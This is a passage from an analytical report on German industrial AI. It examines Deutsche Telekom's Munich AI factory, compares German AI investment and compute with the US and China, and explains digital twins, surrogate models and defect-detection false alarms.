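- In May, TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity* reported that Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, was considering an expansion because the Blackwell capacity had sold out.
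- In September, the stock-market site FinanzNachrichten.de put use at more than 60%, in *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026). Höttges described the capacity that month as largely used, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing Digitale Souveränität*.
- On 9 November, Abolhassan told a press conference that the centre was sold out, as reported by Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*.

The centre was around 60% full in September, even though it had sold out in May. Abolhassan's remarks in November probably explain this discrepancy. He said that customers mainly wanted the Blackwell chips, while cards of "the other class" were harder to sell and needed more explaining. Both of Telekom's chip types belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so he evidently meant the B200s by "Blackwell" and the RTX PRO cards by "the other class".

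On the estimate above, the B200s make up about two-thirds of the chips. If customers had rented all the B200s by May and hardly any RTX PRO cards by September, use of the whole centre would have been a little over 60%, as reported. Some capacity may also have been sold but not yet used, because customers often sign contracts months before they start work.

Kühn did not specify whether the February figure meant a third of the installed machines or a third of 10,000 chips. When the centre opened, heise online found that its four computer rooms were far from complete, so a third of the installed machines would have been much less than a third of 10,000 chips.

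In November, the Bayerische Staatszeitung carried a dpa report that the first stage was fully utilised. Either customers had taken up the RTX PRO cards since September, or the claim again referred only to the B200s. The second explanation seems more likely, because Abolhassan had called the centre sold out at the same event where he complained about the slow-selling cards, and Telekom has announced only successors to the B200 for the expansion.

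This matters for the industrial strategy because the RTX PRO cards are the natural hardware for digital twins and virtual factories, so the capacity best suited to factory planning appears to have sold worst. Manufacturers may still be interested in the centre, since some engineering simulations run well on B200s and robot makers need those chips for training. But strong demand from factory planners would have filled the RTX PRO servers first.

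Unsold capacity raises the cost of each hour that Telekom does sell. If the hardware lasts five years, an investment of €1 billion comes to about €2.30 per chip per hour when all 10,000 chips are in paid use and €3.80 at 60% use, before electricity, staff and interest. Abolhassan told the press conference that money, space and even electricity were available, but that everyone offering them asked whether Telekom could find enough customers to earn the investment back.

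### The November expansion

Telekom is expanding the site. At a conference around the beginning of June, Höttges announced an increase from 10,000 to 20,000 processors, according to osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich*. In November, Telekom also announced a budget of just under €250 million and a new floor. The centre's electrical capacity will rise from 12 to 20 megawatts, as Le Maistre (2026) reported in *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*. According to the dpa report in the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the number of chips will double with Nvidia's newer B300 model. Bernhard noted, however, that Telekom would not give the exact number or a delivery date.

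Neither the extra power nor the budget seems large enough for another 10,000 B300s. An extra 8 megawatts would allow 800 watts per chip, including cooling. Nvidia puts the maximum draw of a DGX B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts, or nearly 1,800 watts per chip, and B300 servers are unlikely to need less. At that rate, 8 megawatts would supply about 4,500 chips, or somewhat more if they rarely run at full load. The budget would come to €25,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, a quarter of what the first stage cost per chip. For 4,500 chips it would be about €55,000 each, which is more believable for a site that already has its building and connections.

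Doubling the computing power is more plausible than doubling the number of chips. According to Nvidia, the B300 server has 1.5 times the 4-bit performance of the B200 server, so about 4,500 new chips would roughly equal the 6,656 B200s estimated for the first stage. Alternatively, Nvidia may again be contributing money that the €250 million does not include. Until Telekom publishes a chip count, "twice the chips" is best treated as an approximate promise.

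Höttges said Tucherpark will be full once the new floor is ready, and Abolhassan said he had enough interested customers to fill another six or seven floors. Interested customers may not sign contracts, but the B200s sold out within months, which makes his claim credible for that type of chip. Telekom is planning a third stage and may apply its experience to one of the EU's much larger gigafactories, although it has not decided to invest in one.

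### The customers

Telekom names a mixed group of customers. The first eight in the table come from the list of users Bernhard published in November, and the last two from the partners Telekom presented a year earlier.

| Customer or partner | Business | Use of the Munich centre |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Factory and engineering software | Offers Simcenter simulations to its own customers and uses the centre itself |
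| Daimler Truck | Lorries | Tests new vehicle functions |
| Agile Robots | Industrial robots | Develops a general AI model for controlling its robots |
| Wandelbots | Software for industrial robots | Automates robots through software |
| PhysicsX | AI for engineering | Simulates products to shorten their development |
| Currenta | Services for chemical plants | No details given |
| Noxtua | AI for lawyers | No details given |
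| Soofi | Research project | Trains an open European language model |
| Perplexity | AI search engine | Plans to answer German users' questions on servers in Germany |
| Quantum Systems | Drones | Plans to use AI for unmanned aircraft |

Daimler Truck has the most concrete result. Abolhassan said in November that the company's tests of new vehicle functions now take less than a day, down from seven. This could shorten development considerably for a company that repeats such tests many times, because engineers can correct a fault the next morning instead of the next week.

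But the example comes from the seller, and Abolhassan gave few details, so it is unclear which functions Daimler Truck tests, how often, and what computers it used before. If the company simply moved the same calculations from a small in-house system to many more chips, any large data centre could have produced the same gain. It is also unclear how much sooner faster testing gets a lorry to market, since prototypes, approvals and suppliers take time too.

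Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said in Deutsche Telekom's November 2025 announcement that Mercedes-Benz and BMW could use the centre to run complex simulations with digital twins and greatly speed up the development of new cars. He gave no results. Both carmakers are Siemens customers, but neither is on Bernhard's list of users.

Agile Robots, a Munich company, builds robots that assemble and polish parts for car and electronics makers, and it needs large amounts of computing power to develop the model that controls them. Its machines helped lay the 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable in the data centre, and one of its humanoid robots pressed the button at the opening. The German strategy is meant to produce companies like this, though Agile Robots sells AI to manufacturers and is not an old manufacturer with decades of machine data.

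### How much of it is industrial, and how much is small firms

Six of the eight users on Bernhard's list make physical goods or serve companies that do, so the word "industrial" in the centre's name fits most of the listed users. Their computing needs may differ widely, though. Training one large language model can occupy hundreds of chips for weeks, while a company testing a quality-control system may need only a few. Noxtua and Soofi could use more of the centre than several industrial customers combined, or much less. Telekom has published no breakdown by chip hours or revenue.

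The list also mixes buyers with suppliers. Siemens and PhysicsX both use the platform and sell software on it, so some of their use reflects demand from other companies, and some may be preparation for customers they don't yet have. Public institutions also account for some of the centre's use, although politicians have praised it as a project without state money. Leibniz University Hannover awarded Telekom the contract for Soofi's computing power. In June, Höttges expected demand for AI computing in Germany to come either from industry using its own production data or from government.

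Evidence of use by small firms is thinner still. Bernhard's list contains no traditional Mittelstand manufacturer. Agile Robots, Wandelbots, PhysicsX and Noxtua are young technology companies, which tend to employ AI specialists who can use rented GPUs. Deutsche Telekom's *Media kit Industrial AI Cloud* includes an item headed "Sovereignty for the SMEs", about EDAG Group relying on Telekom's AI and cloud infrastructure. But EDAG, which develops vehicles for the car industry, employs thousands of people.

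Small manufacturers may be using the Munich centre without appearing on any list of its users. A machine builder that rents Simcenter by the hour would be a customer of Siemens, so only Siemens would be listed. T-Systems' marketing page, *Industrial AI Cloud*, names small and medium-sized companies among the service's main target groups and suggests uses that would suit them, such as quality control and predicting when a machine will need maintenance.

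The Mittelstand is difficult to reach because it needs advice, Abolhassan said in November. He said it is not so easy to pick a general AI model and build an industrial application on it. Telekom keeps 40 models ready in Munich and wants to guide such customers closely. A firm without AI engineers needs someone to examine its machines, clean up its data and connect the result to its production, and installing more chips on a new floor does not provide that help.

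## German spending and computing power beside the United States and China

Even after its expansion, Telekom's Munich centre will have only about 2% of the electrical capacity of the largest American AI data centre. American data centres of all kinds had about 18 times the capacity of German ones in 2024, and American AI companies raised 73 times as much private money as German ones in 2025. No current German or European plan would close these gaps by 2030. The industrial strategy can therefore succeed only if AI for factories needs much less computing power than frontier models. Models that inspect parts or predict faults do, but this is less certain for models that control robots.

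### Private and public money

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by the Stanford University institute HAI, counts private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. The American total is 73 times Germany's, or about 12 times after adjusting for the size of the American economy, which is about six times as large.

Private investment in AI companies misses much of industrial AI because it excludes what established companies spend on their own AI, such as Bosch's €2.4 billion. The German strategy relies on this spending. The measure also makes China look weaker than it is. Relative to GDP, Chinese AI companies raised slightly less private money in 2025 than German ones. But Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which pursue both profit and state priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies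 between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $132 billion those companies raised privately between 2013 and 2025.

German public bodies awarded AI contracts worth $505 million from 2013 to 2024, with 40% of that amount awarded in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The American total was $20.4 billion, but it includes research grants as well as contracts, so comparing the two totals exaggerates the gap.

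### Spending on data centres

Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026) puts investment in German data centres at €23.5 billion for 2026, 57% more than the year before. That is about 0.5% of German GDP. The total evidently covers both buildings and hardware, because Bitkom (2025) estimated the two together at €15.3 billion for 2025.

US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is nearly three times Germany's investment relative to GDP. The gap for AI alone is probably wider, since the German figure also includes data centres for ordinary business software and storage.

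The five largest American cloud companies raised their capital spending from $256 billion in 2024 to $443 billion in 2025 and planned $645 billion for 2026, according to Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, an infographic page based on company announcements. The planned increase for 2026 is 46%, less than Germany's 57%, but it adds about $200 billion, while Germany adds less than €9 billion. Some of the American money pays for things other than AI, and the companies also build abroad, including in Germany. Epoch AI expected their capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need savings or outside money to sustain that spending, which makes the American lead somewhat less secure.

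### Installed computing power

Researchers often measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the company's main AI chip before the Blackwell generation. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share is hard to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for China in Epoch AI's data on known systems as lower bounds, because China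 discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Estimates of Germany's AI computing power differ by a factor of eight. Bitkom's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025) put the capacity of German AI data centres at 530 megawatts in 2025. A server with H100s needs up to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 530 megawatts could run about 400,000 H100s, or 2% of the world total. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, lists only 51,000 H100-equivalents in Germany, or about 0.3%.

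Neither figure is reliable. Bitkom counts electrical connection capacity, and operators may not have filled all of it with modern AI chips. TRG's American total of 39.7 million is twice Epoch AI's figure for the whole world, so the ranking must include unbuilt sites. The true figure probably lies between the two, which fits Epoch AI's May 2025 description of Germany as a marginal player in AI clusters despite its strength in traditional supercomputing.

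Figures for data centres of all kinds are more certain but less informative about AI. The capacities in the table come from a 2024 Bitkom study. Euro Security's *Data centres* summarises the study's figures for Germany and the United States, and Bitkom summarises those for China. According to Bitkom, the United States adds two to three times Germany's entire capacity every year.

| Measure | Germany | United States | China | Source |
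|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 (spent) | $3.9 billion | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Data-centre investment, 2026 | €23.5 billion, all data centres (full-year figure) | 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, a rate of over $400 billion a year | No comparable total | Bitkom; Epoch AI |
| Public AI money (spent) | $0.5 billion, contracts, 2013–24 | $20.4 billion, contracts and grants, 2013–24 | $184 billion, state funds, 2000–23 (estimate) | Stanford HAI |
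| Examples of announced plans (not yet spent) | €18 billion before 2029, public, six technologies | $100–500 billion by 2029, private, the Stargate data centres | $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies | DW; Stanford HAI |
| Capacity of all data centres, 2024 (estimate) | 2.7 gigawatts | 48 gigawatts | 38 gigawatts | Euro Security; Bitkom |
| Share of the world's AI computing power (estimate) | 0.3–2%, 2025 | 72%, since 2022 | About 10%, since 2022 | Germany: calculated from Bitkom and TRG; others: Epoch AI |

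### Munich beside the largest data centres

In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, above it at 1,037 megawatts. Munich's 12 megawatts are about 1.3% of Colossus 2's capacity and 1.2% of New Carlisle's. When Munich reaches 20 megawatts, the shares will be 2.1% and 1.9%.

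That gain may not last, because the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Munich's 20 megawatts would be 0.9% of that. Fairwater alone would exceed the 2,020 megawatts that Bitkom expects all German AI data centres to have in 2030.

These figures describe IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. They do not measure how much electricity a site uses at a given moment. If Telekom's 12 megawatts include cooling, Munich's IT power is nearer 10 megawatts and its share of Colossus 2 is about 1.1%. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so Munich's share could easily be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.8%.

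Power indicates a data centre's size but doesn't reliably indicate its computing performance when sites use different chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 170 megawatts of power and 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing performance. It has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing performance, because Huawei's chips compute less per watt. Comparing sites by power therefore overstates China's computing performance.

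Comparing computing power in H100-equivalents is fairer to Munich, which uses modern Nvidia chips. One B200 has about 2.3 times the performance of an H100, so Munich's estimated 6,656 B200s equal about 15,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has around 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by the Horinger comparison, so Munich has a little over 1% of its computing power.

Power and peak performance figures don't show what the chips are used for. German industry may benefit more from a megawatt used to shorten Daimler Truck's tests than from one used to answer chatbot questions in Tennessee, but a company with a thousand megawatts can do both.

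### What Germany has planned

The High-Tech Agenda, the main federal programme, has €18 billion to cover AI, quantum computing, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral mobility. An equal split would leave €3 billion for AI, or about €750 million a year over four years. The five American cloud companies spent as much as the programme's entire budget in about 17 days of 2025. The programme has aims other than building data centres, so the comparison shows only that public money on this scale cannot make up for the missing private investment.

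The federal government also adopted a data-centre strategy in March 2026, which it describes as a building block for leadership in the same six technologies. The strategy aims to double Germany's computing capacity by 2030 and at least quadruple its capacity for AI.

The AI target is less ambitious than it sounds, because four months before the strategy appeared, Bitkom already expected AI capacity to rise from 530 to 2,020 megawatts by 2030, almost a quadrupling. The target for total capacity is more ambitious, since Bitkom forecast growth of only 70%. In a parliamentary question answered in the Bundesregierung's *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität*, members from the Left party pointed out that the strategy names no measure of actual computing capacity and mostly describes the present situation in terms of electrical power. The government could therefore claim success with data centres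 that have large power connections but are half empty. On the other hand, newer chips could quadruple computing performance with much less than four times the power.

Private companies are building most of the new sites. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, plans to open a large data centre at Lübbenau in Brandenburg at the end of 2027. Part of the investment in German data centres comes from American companies. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion through 2040, and Microsoft announced an investment of €3.2 billion in 2024, according to *Germany AI in Manufacturing*, a market guide from the US International Trade Administration. Google has announced $6.4 billion for 2026 to 2029.

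Made for Germany, a group of about 150 companies and investors that Siemens and Deutsche Bank set up, has published much larger numbers. Stanciuc reported three of them in October 2026:

- Members invested more than €200 billion in 2025.
- They intend to have invested more than €850 billion by 2028.
- The group sees potential investment in Germany of up to €4.1 trillion by 2035 in AI, energy and defence.

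None of these figures is an AI budget, and only the first is money already spent. If the €850 billion includes the 2025 investment, about €650 billion remains for 2026 to 2028, or about €217 billion a year. That is hardly more than members invested in 2025, so the pledge may mostly continue their usual spending. The €4.1 trillion is an estimate of what could happen, not a promise. Spread over ten years, it would be €410 billion a year, about twice the members' 2025 investment.

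### Electricity prices and grid connections

German data centres will use about 23 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2026, according to Bitkom. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Boom lässt Strombedarf von Rechenzentren stark steigen* (2026) reported that this is as much as 6.5 million households use, and that the grids can barely keep up with demand. If AI capacity grows as Bitkom expects, the additional chips could use up to another 13 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030, not counting cooling.

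The federal strategy (Bundestag, 2026) therefore begins its energy section with securing and speeding up grid connections, followed by supplying data centres entirely with renewable electricity and then by competitive electricity prices.

That order makes economic sense because chips cost far more than the electricity they use. If power in Germany cost ten cents more per kilowatt-hour than in a rival location, a data centre drawing a constant 12 megawatts would cost about €10.5 million more a year to run. Munich's first stage costs about €200 million a year when spread over five years, so the higher power price would add roughly 5%.

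Higher electricity prices are a greater disadvantage for operators that build more cheaply. Colossus 2 will cost $58 billion for 1,531 megawatts when complete, according to Epoch AI (2026), or about €34 million per megawatt, compared with about €83 million in Munich. At the American construction cost, paying ten cents more per kilowatt-hour would add about 13% to the site's yearly cost. This would hurt a company that rents out computing power on thin margins but matter little to a machine builder that needs a few chips. Lacking a grid connection is worse than paying more for electricity, because expensive chips generate no revenue without power.

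Höttges said in November that the European Union's terms, rather than the site or the power supply, were holding back the much larger data centre Telekom is considering in Bavaria. Other developers may have more trouble with sites and power, since Telekom has had longer than most to look for sites.

### The EU gigafactories

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, November 2026). That averages about €4.3 billion per site.

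At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, €4.3 billion would pay for nearly 130 megawatts, which fits Höttges's remark that a Telekom gigafactory could reach three-digit megawatts. All seven gigafactories together would have around 890 megawatts, slightly less than Colossus 2 has now. At Munich's cost per megawatt, they would have only 360 megawatts. When complete, Colossus 2 will have cost nearly twice as much as the whole European programme.

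Höttges wants a gigafactory for Germany but told journalists that Telekom's investors could not finance one on the current terms. According to Bernhard, he had two objections. He said the original plan had guaranteed 30 to 35% utilisation, but only for the computing part, so operators could count on 10 to 15% at most. He also objected that operators must keep 60% of their capacity available for public bodies, which would leave them with high costs for idle machines.

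The most plausible reading is that public bodies would reserve much more than they promise to pay for. A gigafactory with 100 chips, for example, might hold 60 for public users, who pay for 15, and offer the other 40 to companies. Even if it sold all 40, only 55 chips would earn money. At Munich's construction cost, the hardware would cost about €4.15 per paid chip-hour, compared with €2.30 at full use. Private customers would have to pay the difference or go to an American cloud company.

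Höttges's first objection is harder to follow. A drop from 30–35% to 10–15% implies that computing accounts for only about a third to two-fifths of the total, yet chips and servers usually make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. He may have been counting other costs, such as those of running the site over its lifetime. He was also bargaining in public for better terms, which gave him a reason to choose the least favourable reading of the tender.

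The second objection is sound if the 60% rule works as he described it. The EU reasonably wants public access in return for public money, since universities and small firms might otherwise get little time on the machines. But it could deal with the idle machines by reserving a smaller share, paying for all the capacity it reserves, or letting operators sell unused public hours to companies at short notice. Le Maistre likewise reported that Telekom was unsure whether the project would be financially viable.

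Even if the EU changes the terms, Europe will not catch up through this programme. Bitkom expects American data centres to have four times the power of Europe's in 2035, and Chinese ones almost two and a half times, according to *USA und China bauen viel mehr Rechenzentren als Europa*, a report by BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster.

### How much computing power industrial AI needs

Supporters of the strategy reply that Germany need not catch up, because the specialised models that Krüger favours are much cheaper to train. The following rough estimates of the possible saving are based on B200 chips at €4 per chip-hour. This is slightly more than Munich's hardware costs at 60% use, which leaves a little for electricity and staff. The lengths of the training runs are assumed to be typical of each kind of model.

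| Model | Assumed training run | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detector for one kind of part | 8 chips for two weeks | 2,700 | €11,000 |
| General model for controlling robots | 512 chips for four weeks | 344,000 | €1.4 million |
| Frontier model | 200,000 chips for 90 days | 432 million | €1.7 billion |

Munich's estimated 6,656 B200s would need 24 minutes to do the computing for the fault detector, a little over two days for the robot model, and more than seven years for the frontier model.

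This comparison would hold even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. Many fault detectors need only one chip for a few hours. A company that builds at the scale of Colossus 2 would also pay less than €4 per B200-hour, perhaps €1.50 for the hardware, which would cut the cost of the frontier run to about €650 million. But developers spend far more on experiments and failed attempts than on the final run. OpenAI's computing cost about $16 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's report, and roughly half of that went on research and development. The largest runs are also growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that one run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents by about 2027. Using that many for 90 days at €4 per B200-hour would cost over €9 billion.

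Krüger is right about computing power for narrow factory models. A Mittelstand firm that can afford a new machine tool can also afford to train a fault detector, and it will probably spend more on collecting and labelling pictures of faults than on chips. However, developers often make such models by adapting a general model that another company trained and published, so the low cost depends partly on that company having paid for the expensive training.

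Robot models are a less certain case, although they are affordable now and Germany is not hopelessly outspent in this field. Private investment in robotics companies that use AI was $7.8 billion worldwide in 2025, compared with $143 billion for the category that includes AI infrastructure and general models. Germany's AI companies of all kinds received $3.9 billion, equal to half the robotics total. But Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that builds general models for robots, raised $600 million in a single round in November 2025. If robot models improve with size as language models have, Agile Robots might need a gigafactory after all, because a training run a hundred times larger than the one in the table would cost about €140 million and occupy all of Munich's B200s for seven months.

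Training is also only part of the demand for computing power. A fault detector has to run whenever the production line does, and engineers who simulate whole plants need chips every time they test a change. Small models can often run on a cheap computer beside the machine, but larger ones that interpret video or plan a robot's movements need more computing power. A thousand factories that each used ten chips around the clock would take up the Munich centre's full capacity, and Germany has tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses.

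## How virtual factories and factory robots work, and what they have saved

The best-documented savings from industrial AI in German companies are in time. BMW, for example, now takes three days instead of almost four weeks to check whether a new car fits through its production lines. Most published figures for money saved are company estimates. In its first trial of a humanoid robot, BMW counted hours and parts but gave no figure for savings. Nearly all these numbers come from companies that use or sell the systems, so a "measured" result is one that a company observed in operation. This is better evidence than a forecast but weaker than an independent test.

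### Testing a production line before building it

A virtual factory is a digital twin of a whole plant, a computer model that engineers update to match the real plant and use to test changes. It combines geometry (the shape and position of walls, machines and products), machine data (how fast each station works and how often it stops) and physics (how objects move, fall and collide). Geometry alone shows whether a robot fits into a gap. Adding machine data shows whether the robot can keep up with the station before it, and adding physics shows whether it will drop the part.

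BMW has digital twins of more than 30 production sites. In *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory* (June 2025), its press officer Schmerbeck described how planners use them before a new model goes into production. The software takes the car's design data and a 3D scan of the existing line, then moves and turns the virtual car along the route the real one will follow. Wherever the car would come too close to a pillar, pipe or robot, the planners get a warning and can change the line.

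BMW's workers used to do this check by guiding a real car body through the lines by hand, often over several weekends. In the paint shop, they sometimes had to empty and clean the tanks where bodies are dipped for priming. The reduction from almost four weeks to three days is believable because BMW is comparing two ways of doing the same job. BMW also saves this time with every launch, and it planned to bring more than 40 new or updated vehicles into production by 2027. Checking each vehicle once this way would save about 1,000 days in total, although many of those days would have overlapped at different plants.

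However, a collision check needs accurate scans and a lot of geometry, but no machine learning. BMW's clearest result therefore owes more to digital planning than to AI, which the company is only now adding to the virtual factory as assistants and agents. BMW's other figure, up to 30% lower production planning costs, is a projection. Planning is probably a small part of a car's cost, so even the full 30% would matter less than getting a new model into production on time. According to Autocar Professional's *BMW sees tomorrow today*, BMW also had a virtual factory ready two years before series production, when moving a robot still costs almost nothing.

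Siemens uses a digital twin to plan daily production at its electronics factory in Erlangen, where about 1,000 people make drives and other power electronics. When new orders arrive, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, draw up several production plans and show planners how each would affect the plant's targets. Siemens tests the proposals on a digital twin of the whole factory. People still settle the plan in dialogue with the agents, according to a dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*.

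Siemens announced in October 2026 that this kind of planning "can enable cost savings of up to 20 percent". It didn't specify which costs, and a 20% cut in the cost of running a plant would be worth far more than a 20% cut in the cost of scheduling. "Up to" also means the claim would be true even if savings reached 20% in only one week.

Cedrik Neike of Siemens gave a more useful number, a 7% annual increase in productivity at Erlangen. At that rate, productivity doubles in about ten years. Siemens and Nvidia developed the new tools in less than ten months, so most of the gain must come from older improvements, including the more than 100 AI algorithms already in use there. Siemens presents Erlangen as a blueprint for other factories and is investing €500 million in the site through 2030, or about €500,000 per employee. Only part of that money pays for AI, but few family firms could afford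 to copy everything Siemens is doing there.

### Predicting the result of a simulation

Engineers also simulate products, for instance to find out how air flows around a lorry or how far a bracket bends. The software divides the object into many small cells and solves the equations of physics for all of them, which can take hours or days. A surrogate model is a neural network that learns from many of these calculations and predicts the result for a new design in seconds.

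Engineers build one in four steps:

1. They choose a few hundred designs that differ in the dimensions they care about, such as thickness or curvature.
2. They run the slow simulation once for each design.
3. They train the network to reproduce the results.
4. They use the network to search through thousands of new designs, and run the slow simulation again on the best few.

In the third step, the training objective is usually to make the average squared error as small as possible:

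L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ( f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ )²

Here xᵢ is one design, yᵢ is the result of its slow simulation, f is the network's prediction, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and N is the number of designs. Developers sometimes add a penalty for predictions that violate a known physical law.

A surrogate saves time only in large searches. If one simulation takes ten hours and training the surrogate requires 500 of them, the engineers need 5,000 hours of computing before they can use it. A team comparing only 50 designs would finish sooner by simulating them all. Simulating 10,000 designs would take 100,000 hours, but a trained surrogate could search them in about three.

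Surrogates typically fail when a new design lies outside the range of the training examples. For example, a bracket 5 millimetres thick might bend 1 millimetre under its load. Bending is inversely proportional to the cube of the thickness, but a surrogate built without that law might just fit a quadratic curve through the results for brackets 4, 5 and 6 millimetres thick. Between 4 and 6 millimetres, the curve is accurate to within about 4%. For a 2-millimetre bracket, it predicts 5.5 millimetres of bending, but the true figure is 15.6. It also predicts that an 8-millimetre bracket will bend more than a 6-millimetre one.

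A neural network is more flexible than this curve but has the same weakness, because nothing in its training penalises wrong answers for designs it never saw. It produces those answers as quickly as the good ones and in the same format. This is a problem in engineering, since the point of a search is often to find a design unlike the existing ones. Running the slow simulation on the designs the surrogate rates highest catches the bad ones among them, but it can't recover a good design that the surrogate rejected.

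PhysicsX, a customer of Telekom's Munich centre, specialises in such engineering models. DW gave no figure for the time they save. Siemens is adding AI to Simcenter, its conventional simulation software. Siemens and NVIDIA (2026) promised to run Siemens's entire simulation portfolio on GPUs and to extend its support for NVIDIA's AI physics models.

A conventional simulation on a GPU solves the same equations faster and remains valid for unusual designs, while a surrogate model skips the equations and may not be valid for them. A claim that "simulation is ten times faster" can refer to either. Telekom did not explain the method behind Daimler Truck's faster tests in Munich, so they could also have come from either. No published German figure here can safely be credited to surrogate models.

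The argument that Germany's old machine records give it an advantage also applies poorly to surrogates, because their training examples come from simulation software. A competitor in Korea or Ohio can buy a licence and generate the same examples. Germany's advantage here is that it sells the software and has engineers who know which designs are worth simulating.

### The "Industrial AI Operating System"

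An ordinary operating system, such as Windows, manages the hardware and programs of one computer. The Industrial AI Operating System that Siemens and Nvidia announced in January 2026 is a collection of products and joint projects under one name. Nvidia contributes computing infrastructure, simulation libraries and AI models. Siemens contributes hardware, industrial software and hundreds of AI specialists. The work falls into four parts:

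- **Chip design.** Siemens is moving its software for designing chips onto Nvidia's GPUs, with a target of making important steps two to ten times faster.
- **Simulation.** This part covers the GPU versions of Siemens's engineering software and the AI physics models.
- **Factories.** An "AI Brain" continuously analyses a plant's digital twin, tests improvements there and passes on the successful ones to the real machines. Erlangen is the first site.
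- **Data centres.** The companies are designing a standard plan for the power supply, cooling and automation of AI factories.

Siemens has since added products around this core. One, Digital Twin Composer, lets a customer build a 3D model of a plant and connect it to live data, according to Siemens' *Bringing AI to the physical world*. At the same trade show in Las Vegas, Siemens (2026) presented nine "industrial copilots", its name for AI assistants.

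Two of the four parts mainly help companies make chips and build data centres, Nvidia's own business. The factory part matters most for the German strategy and is the least finished. In January, several customers were evaluating some of the technology, including Foxconn, HD Hyundai, KION and PepsiCo, according to the announcement. Of these four, only KION, which makes forklift trucks, is German. The foreign interest is good for Siemens and supports the argument that German companies can sell industrial AI abroad. But a German machine builder is less likely to gain a lead from the software if its foreign rivals can buy it too.

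### Finding faults in parts and machines

Developers can train an inspection model to tell good parts from faulty ones if the factory has plenty of photographs of both. But a well-run factory produces few faulty parts, so collecting enough pictures of each kind of fault takes a lot of time and money, according to *GenAI* by Fraunhofer IPA, a research institute for production technology. The institute therefore offers a generator that creates artificial images of faults and labels them automatically.

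The other way is to train only on normal examples. In one common version, a model learns to compress each picture of a good part into a short code and rebuild the picture from that code. It rebuilds normal parts well but scratches badly, because its training pictures contained none. The software measures the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures and raises an alarm if it exceeds a chosen threshold. The same method works for vibration, temperature or electric current, and maintenance systems use it to detect when a bearing starts to behave differently.

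#### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate model produces many false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 1% are defective, and the model catches 95% of the defective parts but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It would flag 95 defective parts and 495 good ones.

- There are 100 defective parts. The model flags 95 of them and misses 5.
- There are 9,900 good parts. The model flags 495 of them.
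- The factory gets 590 alarms, and only 95 of them, or 16%, are real.

The share of real alarms depends on the defect rate p, the share of defects caught r, and the false-alarm rate f:

share of real alarms = p·r / ( p·r + (1 − p)·f )

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are real to 49%, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise that share to about 90%. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then the model misses more defects.

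Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. The model is useless if every alarm stops the line. If a worker instead spends 30 seconds rechecking each flagged part, 590 alarms take about five hours, compared with 83 hours for inspecting all 10,000 parts by hand. The factory then saves a lot of time even though most alarms are wrong.

False alarms are a bigger problem for maintenance systems because they check so often. In 2023, Bosch reported that its anomaly-detection software ran in around 50 of its plants and was connected to more than 2,000 production lines. If such software checked each line once a minute, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% would produce about 2,900 false alarms a day. Engineers usually reduce this number by having the software send an alert only after several unusual readings in a row. Bosch did not report what share of its alarms were real, so its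 figures don't show how well the software works.

#### Artificial pictures at Bosch and Siemens

For years, Bosch's workers in Stuttgart-Feuerbach inspected fuel-injection components by eye because the parts and lines varied too much for earlier automatic systems. Bosch planned to take a large image model trained on data from its many plants and adapt it using artificial images of the parts. The model would then handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person, which is sensible for a system that raises false alarms. Bosch expected artificial images to cut the time needed to introduce a new AI system from 6–12 months to a few weeks. It had already used such images to train the first systems for electric motors in Hildesheim.

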